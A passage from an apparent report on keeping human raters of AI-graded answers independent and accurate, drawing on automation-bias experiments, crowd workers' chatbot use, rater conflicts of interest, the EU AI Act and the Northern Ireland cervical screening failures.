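Before discarding an item, the lab should find out why the experts disagree. If one of them missed a factual error, a source or a working program can show who is right, and the item may be an excellent test of skill. If the guidelines are unclear, the people responsible for them should decide on an answer and explain it to raters before the item is used. Some questions will still have more than one defensible answer. The lab can accept any of these answers, or ask raters to explain their choice and have an expert grade the explanation.

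The experts should work independently before they compare answers, and they should not see the AI grader's labels. If those labels became the answer key, raters would lose points for catching the grader's mistakes.

Raters also need a way to appeal. In the College of American Pathologists' programme, at least three referees review a disputed slide, and the examinee wins if one of them disagrees with the official answer. The programme then removes the slide from future tests. That standard may be too generous for ratings of chatbot answers, where at least one of three referees will often disagree. But appeals still deserve a careful reading, because the rater may have noticed something the experts missed.

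### Leaked items

Test items lose their value once raters know the answers. In the 60-answer test, someone who normally misses 30% of faults has an 8% chance of missing no more than five of the 30 faulty items. If they have learned the answers to ten of those items, the chance rises to about 42%.

Everyone who takes the Pap smear proficiency test must sign a statement that they worked independently and didn't share their results. A signed statement wouldn't be enough for raters who work from home, since they could copy an item into a chat with colleagues or ask another AI model about it. The lab could give each rater a different selection from a large bank of items and supervise at least some of the tests. It should also compare scores on old and new items of similar difficulty. If raters do much better on the old items, they may have seen the answers, and the lab should replace those items.

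Keeping test items secret makes it harder to give useful feedback. One Pap smear test organiser told the advisory committee that detailed feedback could compromise security because it sometimes reused slides. Another organiser saw no problem because it used a computer to assemble each set of slides from a large stock. An AI lab can fully explain a few items from each test to the raters and never use those items for scoring again.

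### Testing with and without the AI grader

A rater who normally sees the grader's verdict should take one test with it and another without it. The unaided score shows what the rater can do alone. The aided score shows how well the rater and grader perform together but, as with the pathologists, it can't show how much the rater contributes. If the grader is right on 54 of 60 answers, a rater who copies every verdict scores 90%.

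The lab therefore needs to include more of the grader's mistakes than a random sample would. It could choose 40 faulty answers that the grader passed and mix them with answers that the grader judged correctly. Each rater would judge a random half of the faulty answers with the grader's verdict visible and the other half without it, so nobody sees the same answer twice.

Suppose a rater catches 14 of 20 faults unaided, but only 8 of 20 when the grader has marked the answers as good. This rater can recognise many of the faults but seems to defer to the grader. A rater who catches 8 in both conditions probably needs more training in the subject. With only 20 answers in each condition, chance could explain a smaller gap than this one, so the lab should repeat the test before judging any one person. The lab can learn sooner whether its raters as a group do worse when they see the grader's verdict.

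## Keeping human judgement independent of the machine

A rater who catches 14 of 20 faults alone, but only 8 after seeing that the grader approved the answers, adds little as a second check. A reviewer needs three kinds of independence. They should give their own answer before seeing the machine's, they should not make the same mistakes as the machine, and their pay should not depend on people who profit from their approval. A lab can easily have one kind without the others. For instance, hiding the grader's verdict doesn't help reviewers catch faults that both people and models find hard to see.

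### Two checks that each miss 10%

Suppose a grader and a rater each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the rater overlooks a tenth of what the grader overlooked, and only 1% of faults pass both checks. If they miss the same items, 10% pass both, and the rater has added nothing. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share $m$ of faults, the share that passes both is

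$$m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

where $\varphi$ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that pass both checks, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (the same misses) | 100 |

Two checks that each miss 20% of faults, independently of each other, together let through 40 faults in 1,000. Two checks that each miss only 10% let through more, 55 in 1,000, if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A lab may therefore gain more from a different kind of reviewer than from a slightly more accurate one.

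People and models seem to find the same items hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 165 American crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Two workers' labels for the same text differed more often, by roughly 14 percentage points, on the texts where models agreed least than on those where models agreed most. This doesn't prove that people and models make the same mistakes, since they may choose different wrong labels. But if the only labels are "good" and "faulty", each item has only one possible wrong label. The crowd workers also agreed less with the study's other human annotators than the models did, so the cheapest human check may add noise without adding much independent judgement.

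Raters can also share a blind spot with one another. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who define a pupil's engagement as raising a hand. They will agree closely, but all of them will overlook the quiet pupils who are following the lesson.

### What suggestions do to people's labels

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it properly, including when the machine flags nothing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how far a model's suggestions shift people's labels towards the model's. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations.

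In the main task, people read short quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 quotes. One group worked unaided, and three others saw the labels GPT-4 chose, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
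|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that the model found. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the answer key changed. A lab will overrate its grader in the same way if it tests the grader against labels from raters who have seen the grader's output. Raters also agree more when they all see the same suggestion, so a lab that monitors agreement would think its labels had become more reliable.

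The suggestions didn't save time, though some of the extra seconds people spent with them may have gone on answering whether they were helpful, a question the unaided group didn't get. People with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on simple test questions. Marking the suggestions as coming from AI made little difference to how often people followed them.

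The change in labels was large enough to alter a conclusion. A majority of unaided raters agreed on only four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With the plain list of suggestions, a majority agreed on 19, and this motive went from the rarest of the personal motives to one of the more common.

Schroeder and colleagues had no independent right answers, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4's suggestions made the labels worse. GPT-4 may have noticed things that hurried crowd workers overlooked. But nobody could tell when its suggestions had corrected the workers and when they had misled them, so the labels were useless for grading GPT-4.

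The experiment also gives a reason not to treat a second model as an independent check. GPT-4's labels were closer to those of Llama, Meta's model (an F1 score of 0.62), than either model's labels were to the unaided majority (0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama). Inconsistency among the crowd workers may explain some of this gap, but the two models could also be misreading the labels in the same way.

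### When the suggestion is wrong

Testing whether wrong suggestions do harm requires items with known answers. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) showed twenty students 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, with a cancer added to 100 of the images. Red boxes marked where a machine had supposedly detected a cancer. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had the box in the right place, 20 had it in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

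When the boxes appeared with the image, students missed only 6% of the cancers that a box marked correctly. They missed far more cancers when the box was wrong or absent, and raised more false alarms when a healthy image had a box.

In the other session, the students searched each image and answered before they saw the box, then answered again. Total misses fell from 29% to 21%, with no reliable change in false alarms. But when the box was right, students missed 11% of cancers instead of 6%. Kunar suggests that some of them stuck to their first answer when they should have changed it.

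This is weaker support for judging first than it seems, because the improvement came mainly from images where the box marked the wrong place. Students had to say whether there was a cancer, but not where. Some may have said yes because of the misplaced box and received credit for a cancer they never saw. They spent about half a second on the second look, compared with one and a quarter seconds on the first, so they probably weren't searching again.

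In a separate experiment, Kunar let students choose whether to see the boxes after answering. They looked at the boxes on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, against 26% when the boxes always appeared, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). A lab that wants raters to use the grader as a second opinion shouldn't rely on them to ask for it.

Experience seems to protect people only partly against wrong suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with a suggested grade on the screen. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

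The answer under review can also mislead a rater, because training a model on human approval can make raters more confident in its wrong answers.

### Four ways to show readers the machine's result

The best evidence from smear reading on when to show the machine's answer is a randomised crossover study. *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) compared four ways of working among 108 certified cytopathologists, who read 1,620 slides. In the table, the reported gains in accuracy are taken to be percentage points.

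| How readers used the machine | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median time per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 66.2% | 72.5% | 200 seconds |
| Its result appeared alongside the slide | 83.5% | 83.3% | 53 seconds |
| Its result appeared after their own reading | 86.4% | 85.7% | 235 seconds |
| It sorted the slides first (triage) | 82.9% | 94.8% | 130 seconds |

All three ways of using the machine were much better than not using it. Reading the slide before seeing the machine's result gave the highest sensitivity, but the advantage over seeing the result alongside the slide was small. In 1,000 slides, 100 of them abnormal, reading first would find about three more abnormal slides and raise about 22 fewer false alarms, but it would take roughly 50 more hours, or about 17 hours for each extra abnormal slide. A short-staffed laboratory could reasonably show the result from the start.

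The averages don't separate slides the machine read correctly from slides it misread, so they can't show how often readers caught its mistakes. Readers preferred having the machine's result alongside, and more than 90% said its help improved their confidence, but these opinions don't show whether they caught its mistakes either. Confidence also rose in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where the suggestions mainly changed people's labels.

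These figures leave out another advantage of reading first, which is that the laboratory gets an unaided answer for every slide, much as it gets two separate readings from hidden prescreening. It can then see how often readers changed their answers after seeing the machine's and, where there is a biopsy, whether the change was right.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Hiding the grader's verdict achieves little if raters consult a chatbot themselves. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write summaries. The researchers estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a chatbot, based on their keystrokes and a program that classified the text.

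*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated the rate of chatbot use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. But workers who were asked not to use chatbots wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords, so such requests can lower the quality of the work.

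More recent evidence comes mostly from what people report. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had seen signs of chatbot use. This share is probably too low, since the most experienced researchers noticed chatbot use more often (60%), and it doesn't measure how many workers used chatbots. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in the survey. The paper also cites a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another marketplace, said they had used a model to answer open-ended questions.

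All these figures are for written answers. A rater who only picks the better of two replies has less to gain from a chatbot, since clicking is quick, but also leaves less evidence of using one. The researchers who noticed chatbot use relied mainly on writing style and suspiciously fast work, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection is not yet feasible even for text.

Labels alone may not show whether a rater relied on a machine. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) took groups of people who had labelled the same items, replaced one person at a time with a model, and tested whether the group's agreement changed. By this test, the model was indistinguishable from a human rater in a set of film ratings, but not in a set of fact-checking judgements.

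A lab can calculate what such copying would cost. Suppose again that the grader and an honest rater each miss 10% of faults independently, but that 30% of the raters' verdicts come from a chatbot with the same blind spots as the grader. The share of faults that passes both checks is then

$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 3.7\%$$

This is nearly four times the rate with honest raters, and the same rate as the earlier table gives for a correlation of 0.3. The lab would still record a human check for every item.

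The following advice is an inference. A lab can check whether raters are copying chatbots by mixing in faulty answers that popular chatbots are known to approve. A rater who usually misses 30% of equally difficult faults would miss 14 or more out of 20 only about three times in 10,000. But items that fool chatbots may also be harder for people, so the lab should first try them on raters it has watched working unaided. The temptation to copy is another reason to pay raters by the hour without a time target. If a task requires looking things up, the lab should say which tools raters may use and ask them to record their use.

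### Who the rater works for

Raters may also lose independence because of who pays them. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in the data supplier Scale AI, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, said it was winding down its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to leave as well.

Secrecy was an obvious concern for these customers, because the tasks a lab sends to a vendor reveal what it is working on. But Scale has also published rankings of AI models, including those of Meta, its largest shareholder. Meta's shares carry no votes, and the stake alone isn't evidence that anyone altered a label or a ranking, but it does give customers a reason to check labels they might otherwise have trusted.

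A vendor without such a shareholder has a milder version of the same problem. It wants the customer to renew the contract, and the person who decides may belong to the team whose model the raters are judging. If that team hopes to release the model next week, it won't welcome a vendor that reports many faults. The raters' managers can notice which reports please the customer even if nobody asks for lenient ratings.

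An AI lab could therefore have the raters who audit its models report to a manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the models' release. That manager would choose the audit sample and finalize the guidelines before anyone sees the results. The model team could answer questions about the guidelines, but it couldn't drop inconvenient items or replace raters it found too strict. This advice, like the rest of the advice on separating raters from model teams, is an inference.

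Vendors often rank raters by how closely they match a set of reference labels. Those labels should come from people who haven't seen the automated grader's output, or the vendor will be rewarding automation bias.

Raters who have their own managers within the same company are only partly independent, since the company still pays everyone. For its most important claims, a lab could ask an outside organisation to rejudge a sample, as outside laboratories have reread slides when a smear laboratory came under suspicion. But raters who rarely talk to the model team may not know which new kinds of fault to expect. Regular briefings would help, as long as they cover what to look for and not how many faults the team hopes to see.

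### Judging first and settling disagreements

A lab can combine these ideas in one procedure, which is again an inference from the experiments:

1. The rater judges the answer without seeing the grader's verdict, and the rating tool locks the rater's verdict.
2. The tool shows the grader's verdict and reasons. The rater may add a second verdict, but it doesn't replace the first.
3. If the rater's first verdict differs from the grader's, a third person decides, without knowing which verdict came from the machine.

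The third person matters most when the grader is better than the rater. Suppose the grader and the rater each sort the same 1,000 answers into good and faulty. The grader gets 20 wrong, the rater gets 150 wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be wrong on 3 answers and will disagree on 164. The grader will be right in 147 of those disagreements.

If the rater's label is always final, 150 labels will be wrong. If the rater learns from experience to defer to the grader, 20 will be wrong, and the lab is paying for a check that changes nothing. If a specialist settles the 164 disagreements correctly, only 3 will be wrong. A specialist who gets 5% of the disagreements wrong would leave about 11 wrong labels, still well below the grader's 20. So a rater who is much less accurate than the grader can still be valuable, provided the rater judges independently and someone else resolves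 the disagreements.

At ten minutes each, the 164 disagreements would take a specialist about 27 hours. A lab that can't spare that much specialist time could send the specialist all the disagreements about serious faults and a random sample of the rest. The lab would then know roughly how often each side is right, but some errors would remain.

Raters who judge before seeing the machine's output may still judge carelessly. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew they would see the machine's marks afterwards looked at less of the image than people who worked without a machine. Kunar's own results showed no sign that this made people miss more cancers overall. Still, a rater who expects the machine to catch mistakes may well read faster.

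For that reason, a lab should also keep a blind human-only sample, which raters grade knowing that no machine verdict will follow. If they catch a smaller share of seeded faults in ordinary work than in this sample, they are probably relying on the machine grader before they see its answer. The lab would need about 160 seeded faults in each kind of work to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 55%, so it can make this comparison much sooner for a team than for one person.

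### The cost of hiding a good answer

One objection is that hiding useful information from people makes them worse at their jobs, and the evidence supports it. Machine assistance raised sensitivity by at least 16 points in each of Xue's three assisted modes, and the 2026 crossover trial that ReachMD summarised also found large gains for junior readers. In Kunar's experiment, delaying a correct box nearly doubled the misses. With real patients, a hospital would struggle to justify permanently hiding a good machine's output.

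But a lab doesn't need to hide the output permanently, or on every item. Suppose it keeps 5% of the work for people alone, and its raters perform like the cytopathologists, whose sensitivity was 86.4% with the machine's answer shown second and 66.2% without it. Overall sensitivity would fall from 86.4% to 85.4%. The lab could recover most of that loss by running the grader on the 5% afterwards and sending any disagreements to a specialist.

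For the other 95%, the choice depends on what the labels are for. If the lab wants as many reasonably accurate training labels as possible, showing the grader's verdict from the start may be the best use of its raters' time. If it needs the labels to measure the grader or to decide whether a model is safe to release, it should use the slower method.

A lab can also show raters the machine's evidence without its verdict. Raters can check a failed software test or a passage from a cited source and use it to make their own judgement. A verdict such as "no problems found" gives them a reason to stop looking, and they have no evidence to check. Kunar's red boxes fall between evidence and verdict, since they showed students where to look but also implied what they would find there.

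### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

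That duty is weaker than it may sound. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people who knew that the suggestions came from AI followed them about as often as people who didn't. Warning people about automation bias goes further than telling them the source, and training might have more effect. But Article 14 does not require anyone to judge before seeing the machine's answer.

The Act comes closest to requiring independent judgement in its rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

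Article 14 concerns people who oversee a high-risk system in use, such as a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants. It doesn't appear to cover most raters, because someone who compares chatbot answers to produce training data isn't overseeing such a system. The European Commission's *Article 10* is closer to raters' work because it lists annotation and labelling among the steps that need proper data management. But it applies only to data for high-risk systems, and it sets no rules on blind review, workload or who employs the raters.

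Article 14 might apply to raters as the people being evaluated rather than as the overseers. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers' performance. If a company used an AI grader to score its raters and decide who keeps their job, the managers who act on those scores could be the human overseers the article refers to.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, take effect on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules take effect on 2 August 2028.

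## Acting when a reviewer falls below standard

Audits, tests and seeded items can show that a reviewer is missing too much, but they protect people only if the employer acts on the results. The Southern Health and Social Care Trust, a public health body in Northern Ireland, ran a laboratory that handled about 25,000 smears a year. The laboratory measured its screeners for more than a decade and recorded that some were below the national standard. It gave them extra training and support, but let them keep reading smears when their results did not improve enough.

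### The standard and the screeners below it

UK screeners are expected to catch at least 95% of high-grade abnormalities and at least 90% of abnormalities of all grades. Laboratories normally estimate a screener's detection rates from a rapid review, a quick second reading of the slides that the screener has passed.

The Southern Trust's *Summary Learning Report* (2025), an investigation led by an outside chair, reports that the laboratory's high-grade sensitivity stayed above 95% from 2007 to 2023. But its all-grade sensitivity was below 90% from 2014 to 2020, ranging from 84.5% to 89.1%. Two screeners were mainly responsible. Both were well below 90% for seven years and had also missed a significant number of high-grade slides, which the laboratory's high-grade average concealed.

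The laboratory had set its own "action levels" below the national standard. *Summary Report on Issues Related to Northern Ireland Cervical Screening Programme (NICSP)* (Atherton, 2026) found that these drew attention away from screeners who needed urgent inquiry. It is reasonable to allow for chance, since a screener whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% will fall below 90% in about half of all years. But the chance of this happening seven years in a row is 1 in 128, so bad luck is unlikely to explain results like these. A measurement fault could explain them, because it would recur every year.

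### Figures that nobody trusted

The measurement did have faults. By 2014 the laboratory had replaced the rapid review with a second full reading, partly so that its senior staff would read enough slides to meet their minimum caseloads. A full reading finds more of the first reader's misses, which makes the first reader look worse. By the formula for the 10% rescreen, a screener who catches 80% of abnormal slides will seem to catch 91% if the second reader finds 40% of the misses, but 87% if the second reader finds 60%, and so would pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

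Until 2018/19 the laboratory also compared screeners' answers with the final report instead of the rapid reviewer's opinion, and this too gives a lower figure. Atherton found that even the English guidance is inconsistent about which comparison to use.

These faults could make a competent screener look weak, so they also gave everyone a reason to overlook one who really was. NHS England's *Independent Review of the Quality Assurance Arrangements for Cervical Screening* (2025) suggests that people assumed low figures were a data problem and so accepted laboratories' assurances too readily. Inspectors from the Public Health Agency (PHA), which commissioned and checked the screening programme, raised concerns in 2009 and 2014, yet both reports described the laboratory's monitoring as "robust". In 2015 they again questioned some screeners' sensitivity, but the written record reads "all staff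 met national standards".

A simple comparison between screeners would have helped, because the laboratory's methods affected all of them. Those methods can explain a low average more easily than a large gap between two screeners and the rest. Atherton nevertheless concluded that nobody can now say how much of the apparent underperformance came from the data.

### Who could stop someone reading

The trust, as the employer, had the power to remove a screener. The PHA could recommend removal and escalate its concerns to the trust's management. No contract specific to cervical screening set out who was responsible for what. According to the Southern Trust's learning report, the PHA mainly scrutinised the laboratory as a whole, while the trust relied too much on the PHA's visits.

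In September 2019 the inspectors advised the trust to consider taking one screener off screening, because attempts to improve that person's work had failed. The laboratory's clinical lead replied in January 2020 that the screener's figures were within an acceptable range, but the learning report found that this was incorrect. NHS England could not establish whether the inspectors had seen evidence of improvement or had simply accepted the reply. The screener continued screening until October 2021.

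The laboratory would also have struggled to replace these screeners. The two weakest read up to three times as many slides as their colleagues, many of them in poorly monitored overtime, and recruiting was difficult because everyone expected HPV testing to replace most of the work. Removing these screeners would have lengthened the backlog at once, whereas the harm from missed abnormalities might not appear for years. No report gives this as the reason they stayed, but it would have made delay tempting.

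New laboratory managers finally pursued the matter. In 2021, one screener was taken off screening, another asked to move and a third went to a different area. That October, senior laboratory staff alerted the trust's management, and in July 2022 they raised formal concerns.

### Rereading the slides of 17,425 women

The trust then brought in the consultancy arm of the Royal College of Pathologists. The consultancy's May 2023 report found that management had dealt inadequately with persistent underperformance. It concluded that most negative results were correct, but that a significant number of women had probably received negative results on smears that other UK laboratories would have called abnormal. The Southern Trust's *Update on Cervical Cytology Service* (2023) records that the consultancy told the laboratory to set thresholds, deadlines and escalation routes for screeners who did not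 improve. However, the consultancy worked only from documents, and Atherton criticises it for not addressing the calculation problem, which the PHA had asked it to consider.

The consultancy advised against rereading old slides because UK laboratories had no spare capacity. Northern Ireland's move to HPV testing in December 2023 created some by freeing screeners from much of their routine work. Staff in the Belfast, Western and Northern trusts reread the slides, and the Southern laboratory took no part.

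The review covered women whose most recent smear from 2008 to 2021 had been read by one of four underperforming screeners and reported as negative or inadequate. If the slide was missing or unusable, the woman was invited for a new smear. The table combines figures from the Southern Trust's *Cervical Cytology Review* (2024) and the learning report.

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Included in the review | 17,425 |
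| Received an outcome | 16,346 |
| Had a slide reread | 15,566 |
| Slide result unchanged, no follow-up needed | 14,951 (96%) |
| Invited for a specialist examination | 64 |
| Treated for precancerous changes or another significant finding | 11 |

The rereaders found six missed high-grade abnormalities, 24 possible gland-cell abnormalities, and low-grade changes on about 2% of slides. They found no cancers, but this is only partly reassuring because the review left out women who already had a cancer diagnosis.

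Wilson and Brown (2025), in *Independent expert opinion on findings of the Cervical Screening Review*, inferred from these results that the original readings had a high-grade sensitivity of 99.96%. But six misses among 15,566 slides is the share of negative results that were wrong, which is different from the miss rate, a distinction May made in 1974.

If the four screeners had flagged 1% of their slides as high-grade and 6% as milder, a combined 7% that is close to the laboratory's usual total, they would have flagged about 1,170 slides for every 15,566 they passed. By this rough calculation, their high-grade sensitivity would be about 97%, still above the standard. Their all-grade sensitivity would be about 77%, since they would have caught 1,170 abnormal slides and missed about 350.

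The 77% isn't directly comparable with the 90% standard, because people who know why they are rereading a slide tend to report more abnormalities, and a full reading finds more than a rapid one. If a rapid reviewer had found 37% of those 350 misses, the screeners would have scored exactly 90%. The rereading is reassuring about high-grade slides, but it doesn't show that the four screeners met the standard.

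A comparison group would have made the results much easier to interpret. The rereaders could also have received slides from other screeners, without knowing who had screened each slide. Wilson and Brown looked for similar data elsewhere and found none. Three published reviews with different designs had found far more missed abnormalities, which is mildly encouraging.

The quality of the rereading also matters. *UTV sees evidence which raises more questions about the cervical smear programme* (Jordan and McAleese, 2024) reports that accreditation inspectors had found long-term underperformance at the Belfast laboratory too, going back to 2013. This doesn't show that the staff who did the rereading were weak, but a blind comparison group would also have helped to settle that.

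### The women who developed cancer

The reports describe two overlapping groups of twelve women. The first group comes from the 207 women whom the trust diagnosed with cervical cancer between 2009 and 2023. One of the four screeners had read the last smear before diagnosis for twelve of these women, and audits raised concerns about the accuracy of the original result in eight of those twelve cases. The trust said it could not conclude that the missed abnormalities had caused the cancers, according to BBC News' *Eight women developed cancer after smear test misread, says report*.

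The second group, the subject of the learning report, consists of twelve women with cancer whose screening histories had received an "unsatisfactory" audit between 2018 and 2024, regardless of who had read their smears. Screeners had originally passed 19 of their 29 slides as negative, and reviewers found abnormal cells on 14 of those 19. The reviewers knew the women had cancer, and they disagreed about five of the 29 slides.

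The two weakest screeners had passed 13 of the 19 slides, but they also read a lot of slides overall. If nine screeners shared the work and these two each read three times as many slides as each of the others, they would have read 46% of the total, or about nine of the 19. Thirteen is more than that, but the numbers are small and some slides came from the same woman. Senior staff also made mistakes, overruling screeners who had correctly flagged a slide, and some women with borderline results returned to routine screening after a negative HPV test, as policy then required.

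### What the reports agree on

The reports conflict mostly because they cover different questions. The Royal College's consultancy examined how the laboratory managed its screeners and found serious failures. The rereading checked whether thousands of women needed treatment and found that few did. A third analysis found no statistical difference in cancer rates between the Southern area and the rest of Northern Ireland, but Atherton notes that it would have detected only an egregious failure.

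Atherton's conclusions, published in May 2026, fit this evidence. Atherton found that management failed at both the trust and the PHA, and that widespread harm is unlikely, but that nobody can rule out harm to some women or prove that underperformance caused a particular cancer.

Many of the affected women do not think this settles the matter. Stella McLoughlin of the campaign group Ladies with Letters told BBC News that people had not been held to account and that managers had failed to manage the screeners. Women in the learning report's group also objected to how they heard about the errors. None of those interviewed remembered being told that an audit was under way. One threw away the letter offering her the results because she took it for a survey, and another called the written summary of her meeting "sanitised".

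Some women want a statutory public inquiry, which could compel people to give evidence. They want to know who knew of the problem and why those people let it continue, which rereading slides can't answer. Atherton thought an inquiry was unlikely to resolve the technical questions but accepted that it would give more assurance that witnesses were telling the truth. O'Hare (2026) reports in *McNulty calls for cervical screening inquiry* that the Assembly debated the demand in November 2026 and that the health minister did not commit to an inquiry.

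### Twelve misses out of 60

The advice for AI labs from here on is an inference from the Northern Irish case and the arithmetic.

Suppose a team of raters misses 10% of seeded faults, and one rater misses 12 out of 60. The rater's measured miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 32%. The chance that a rater who really misses 10% would do this badly is

$$P(X \geq 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{60} \binom{60}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{60-k} \approx 1.5\%$$

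Bad luck could still be the explanation, though, because the lab checks every rater. In a team of 50 equally good raters, there is a 52% chance that at least one will miss 12 or more in any given round.

Suppose that one rater in ten is weak and misses 25% of faults, while the others miss 10%. A weak rater is about nine times as likely as an ordinary one to miss exactly 12. But ordinary raters are nine times as common, so the odds that this rater is weak are roughly even. The result justifies checking the rater's work more closely, but not dismissing the rater.

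The next table shows how the choice of trigger affects a team of 50.

| Misses out of 60 that trigger a check | Ordinary raters flagged per round, if all 50 miss 10% | Chance of flagging a rater who misses 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 3.7 | 95% |
| 12 or more | 0.7 | 85% |
| 14 or more | 0.1 | 67% |

If the trigger only starts extra checks, a lab can reasonably set it at 10. The lab should also combine results over a longer period, because a single round will often fail to identify a rater who misses 15% of faults. Over 240 seeded faults, an ordinary rater has about a 1% chance of missing 36 or more, while a rater who misses 15% has about an even chance.

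Managers should compare raters with colleagues who judged the same items or equally difficult ones. Otherwise a low score may only mean that a rater handles the hardest subject, and managers will have the same excuse that the Southern Trust had.

### From the trigger to a decision

A lab could write the steps down before anyone reaches the trigger:

1. **Extra checks.** From the day of the trigger, a second rater judges everything the first one passes. The manager also checks the rater's hours and pace, and doesn't give the rater overtime.
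2. **Retraining.** A specialist goes through the missed faults with the rater. If they are mostly of one kind, the rater may need only a short lesson on it.
3. **A fresh test.** The rater judges 120 new seeded faults in normal work. At the earlier rate of 100 a month, this takes about five weeks.
4. **A decision.** If the rater misses 20 or more of the 120, the lab stops using that rater's verdict as the final word on any item.

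An ordinary rater has about a 1.6% chance of failing the fresh test, and one who still misses 25% has about a 99% chance. The first 60 items shouldn't count towards this result, since the lab selected the rater for scoring badly on them. Many of the raters it selects will be ordinary, so everyone selected should keep their normal pay during the checks.

A rater who fails could still do work that another person checks, or move to a subject where their results are good. The lab could offer a second round of retraining, but should keep the restriction in place until the rater passes. The Southern laboratory treated training and support as a reason to let people continue.

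The person who decides what happens to a rater who falls below standard should not also be responsible for clearing the backlog. If a manager wants an exception, someone outside the team should examine the rater's seeded results rather than rely on an assurance that the rater is now performing acceptably, and the exception should have an end date. The lab also needs spare raters, or it will find reasons to keep a weak rater who does a large share of the work.

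### Going back over the rater's old labels

When a rater fails, the lab should review the rater's earlier labels back to the last period in which their results were reliably good, not just to the date of the first complaint.

Suppose the rater has judged 20,000 answers since then, of which 100 (0.5%) were faulty. At a miss rate of 25%, the rater passed 25 faulty answers, where an ordinary colleague would have passed 10. Rereading everything would take 667 hours at two minutes an answer. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one missed fault on average, too few for a useful comparison with other raters.

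Unlike hospitals, AI labs can save work by deleting the doubtful labels from the training data without rereading them, as long as this doesn't remove most of the examples on some subject. They can then concentrate on rereading labels that someone has already relied on, such as those used to approve a model's release. They could start with answers on topics where a miss does serious harm and answers that their current AI grader flags as suspicious, and add a random sample of the rest.

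The Northern Irish review similarly concentrated on each woman's latest smear, because her current care depended on it. When a lab rereads a rater's work, it should mix in answers that other raters passed, without telling the rereaders who judged which. If they find faults at the same rate in both sets, the rater may have been no worse than the rest of the team, and the lab has a wider problem.

As soon as the lab has good reason to doubt the labels, it should tell the people who used them. The notice should list the affected labels, the models trained on them and what the lab has found so far, so that nobody mistakes it for a routine message.

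## Looking back after a missed case

The review in Northern Ireland started with screeners whose results were poor. More often, a look-back starts when a laboratory finds a serious abnormality in a woman and rechecks her earlier slides to see whether somebody missed it.

### The five-year rule

Whenever a US laboratory finds a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to reread all the woman's negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue an amended report.

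That last condition probably excludes most misses, because by then her doctor already knows that something is seriously wrong. The rule doesn't require anyone to tell her about a missed abnormality that no longer affects her treatment. It also covers only the slides that laboratory has, so if she has changed laboratories, her older slides may not be reread.

Laboratories must keep smear slides for at least five years and reports for ten, and must arrange for both to stay available if the laboratory closes. They may lend slides for proficiency tests only if they can get them back. They must also record the first reading of each slide and the result of any rescreen. Five years is short for this disease, because early changes typically take at least ten years to become cancer, according to HSE's *Expert Reference Group Interval Cancer Report CervicalCheck* (2020), a report for Ireland's public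 health service.

### Why look-backs find so many misses

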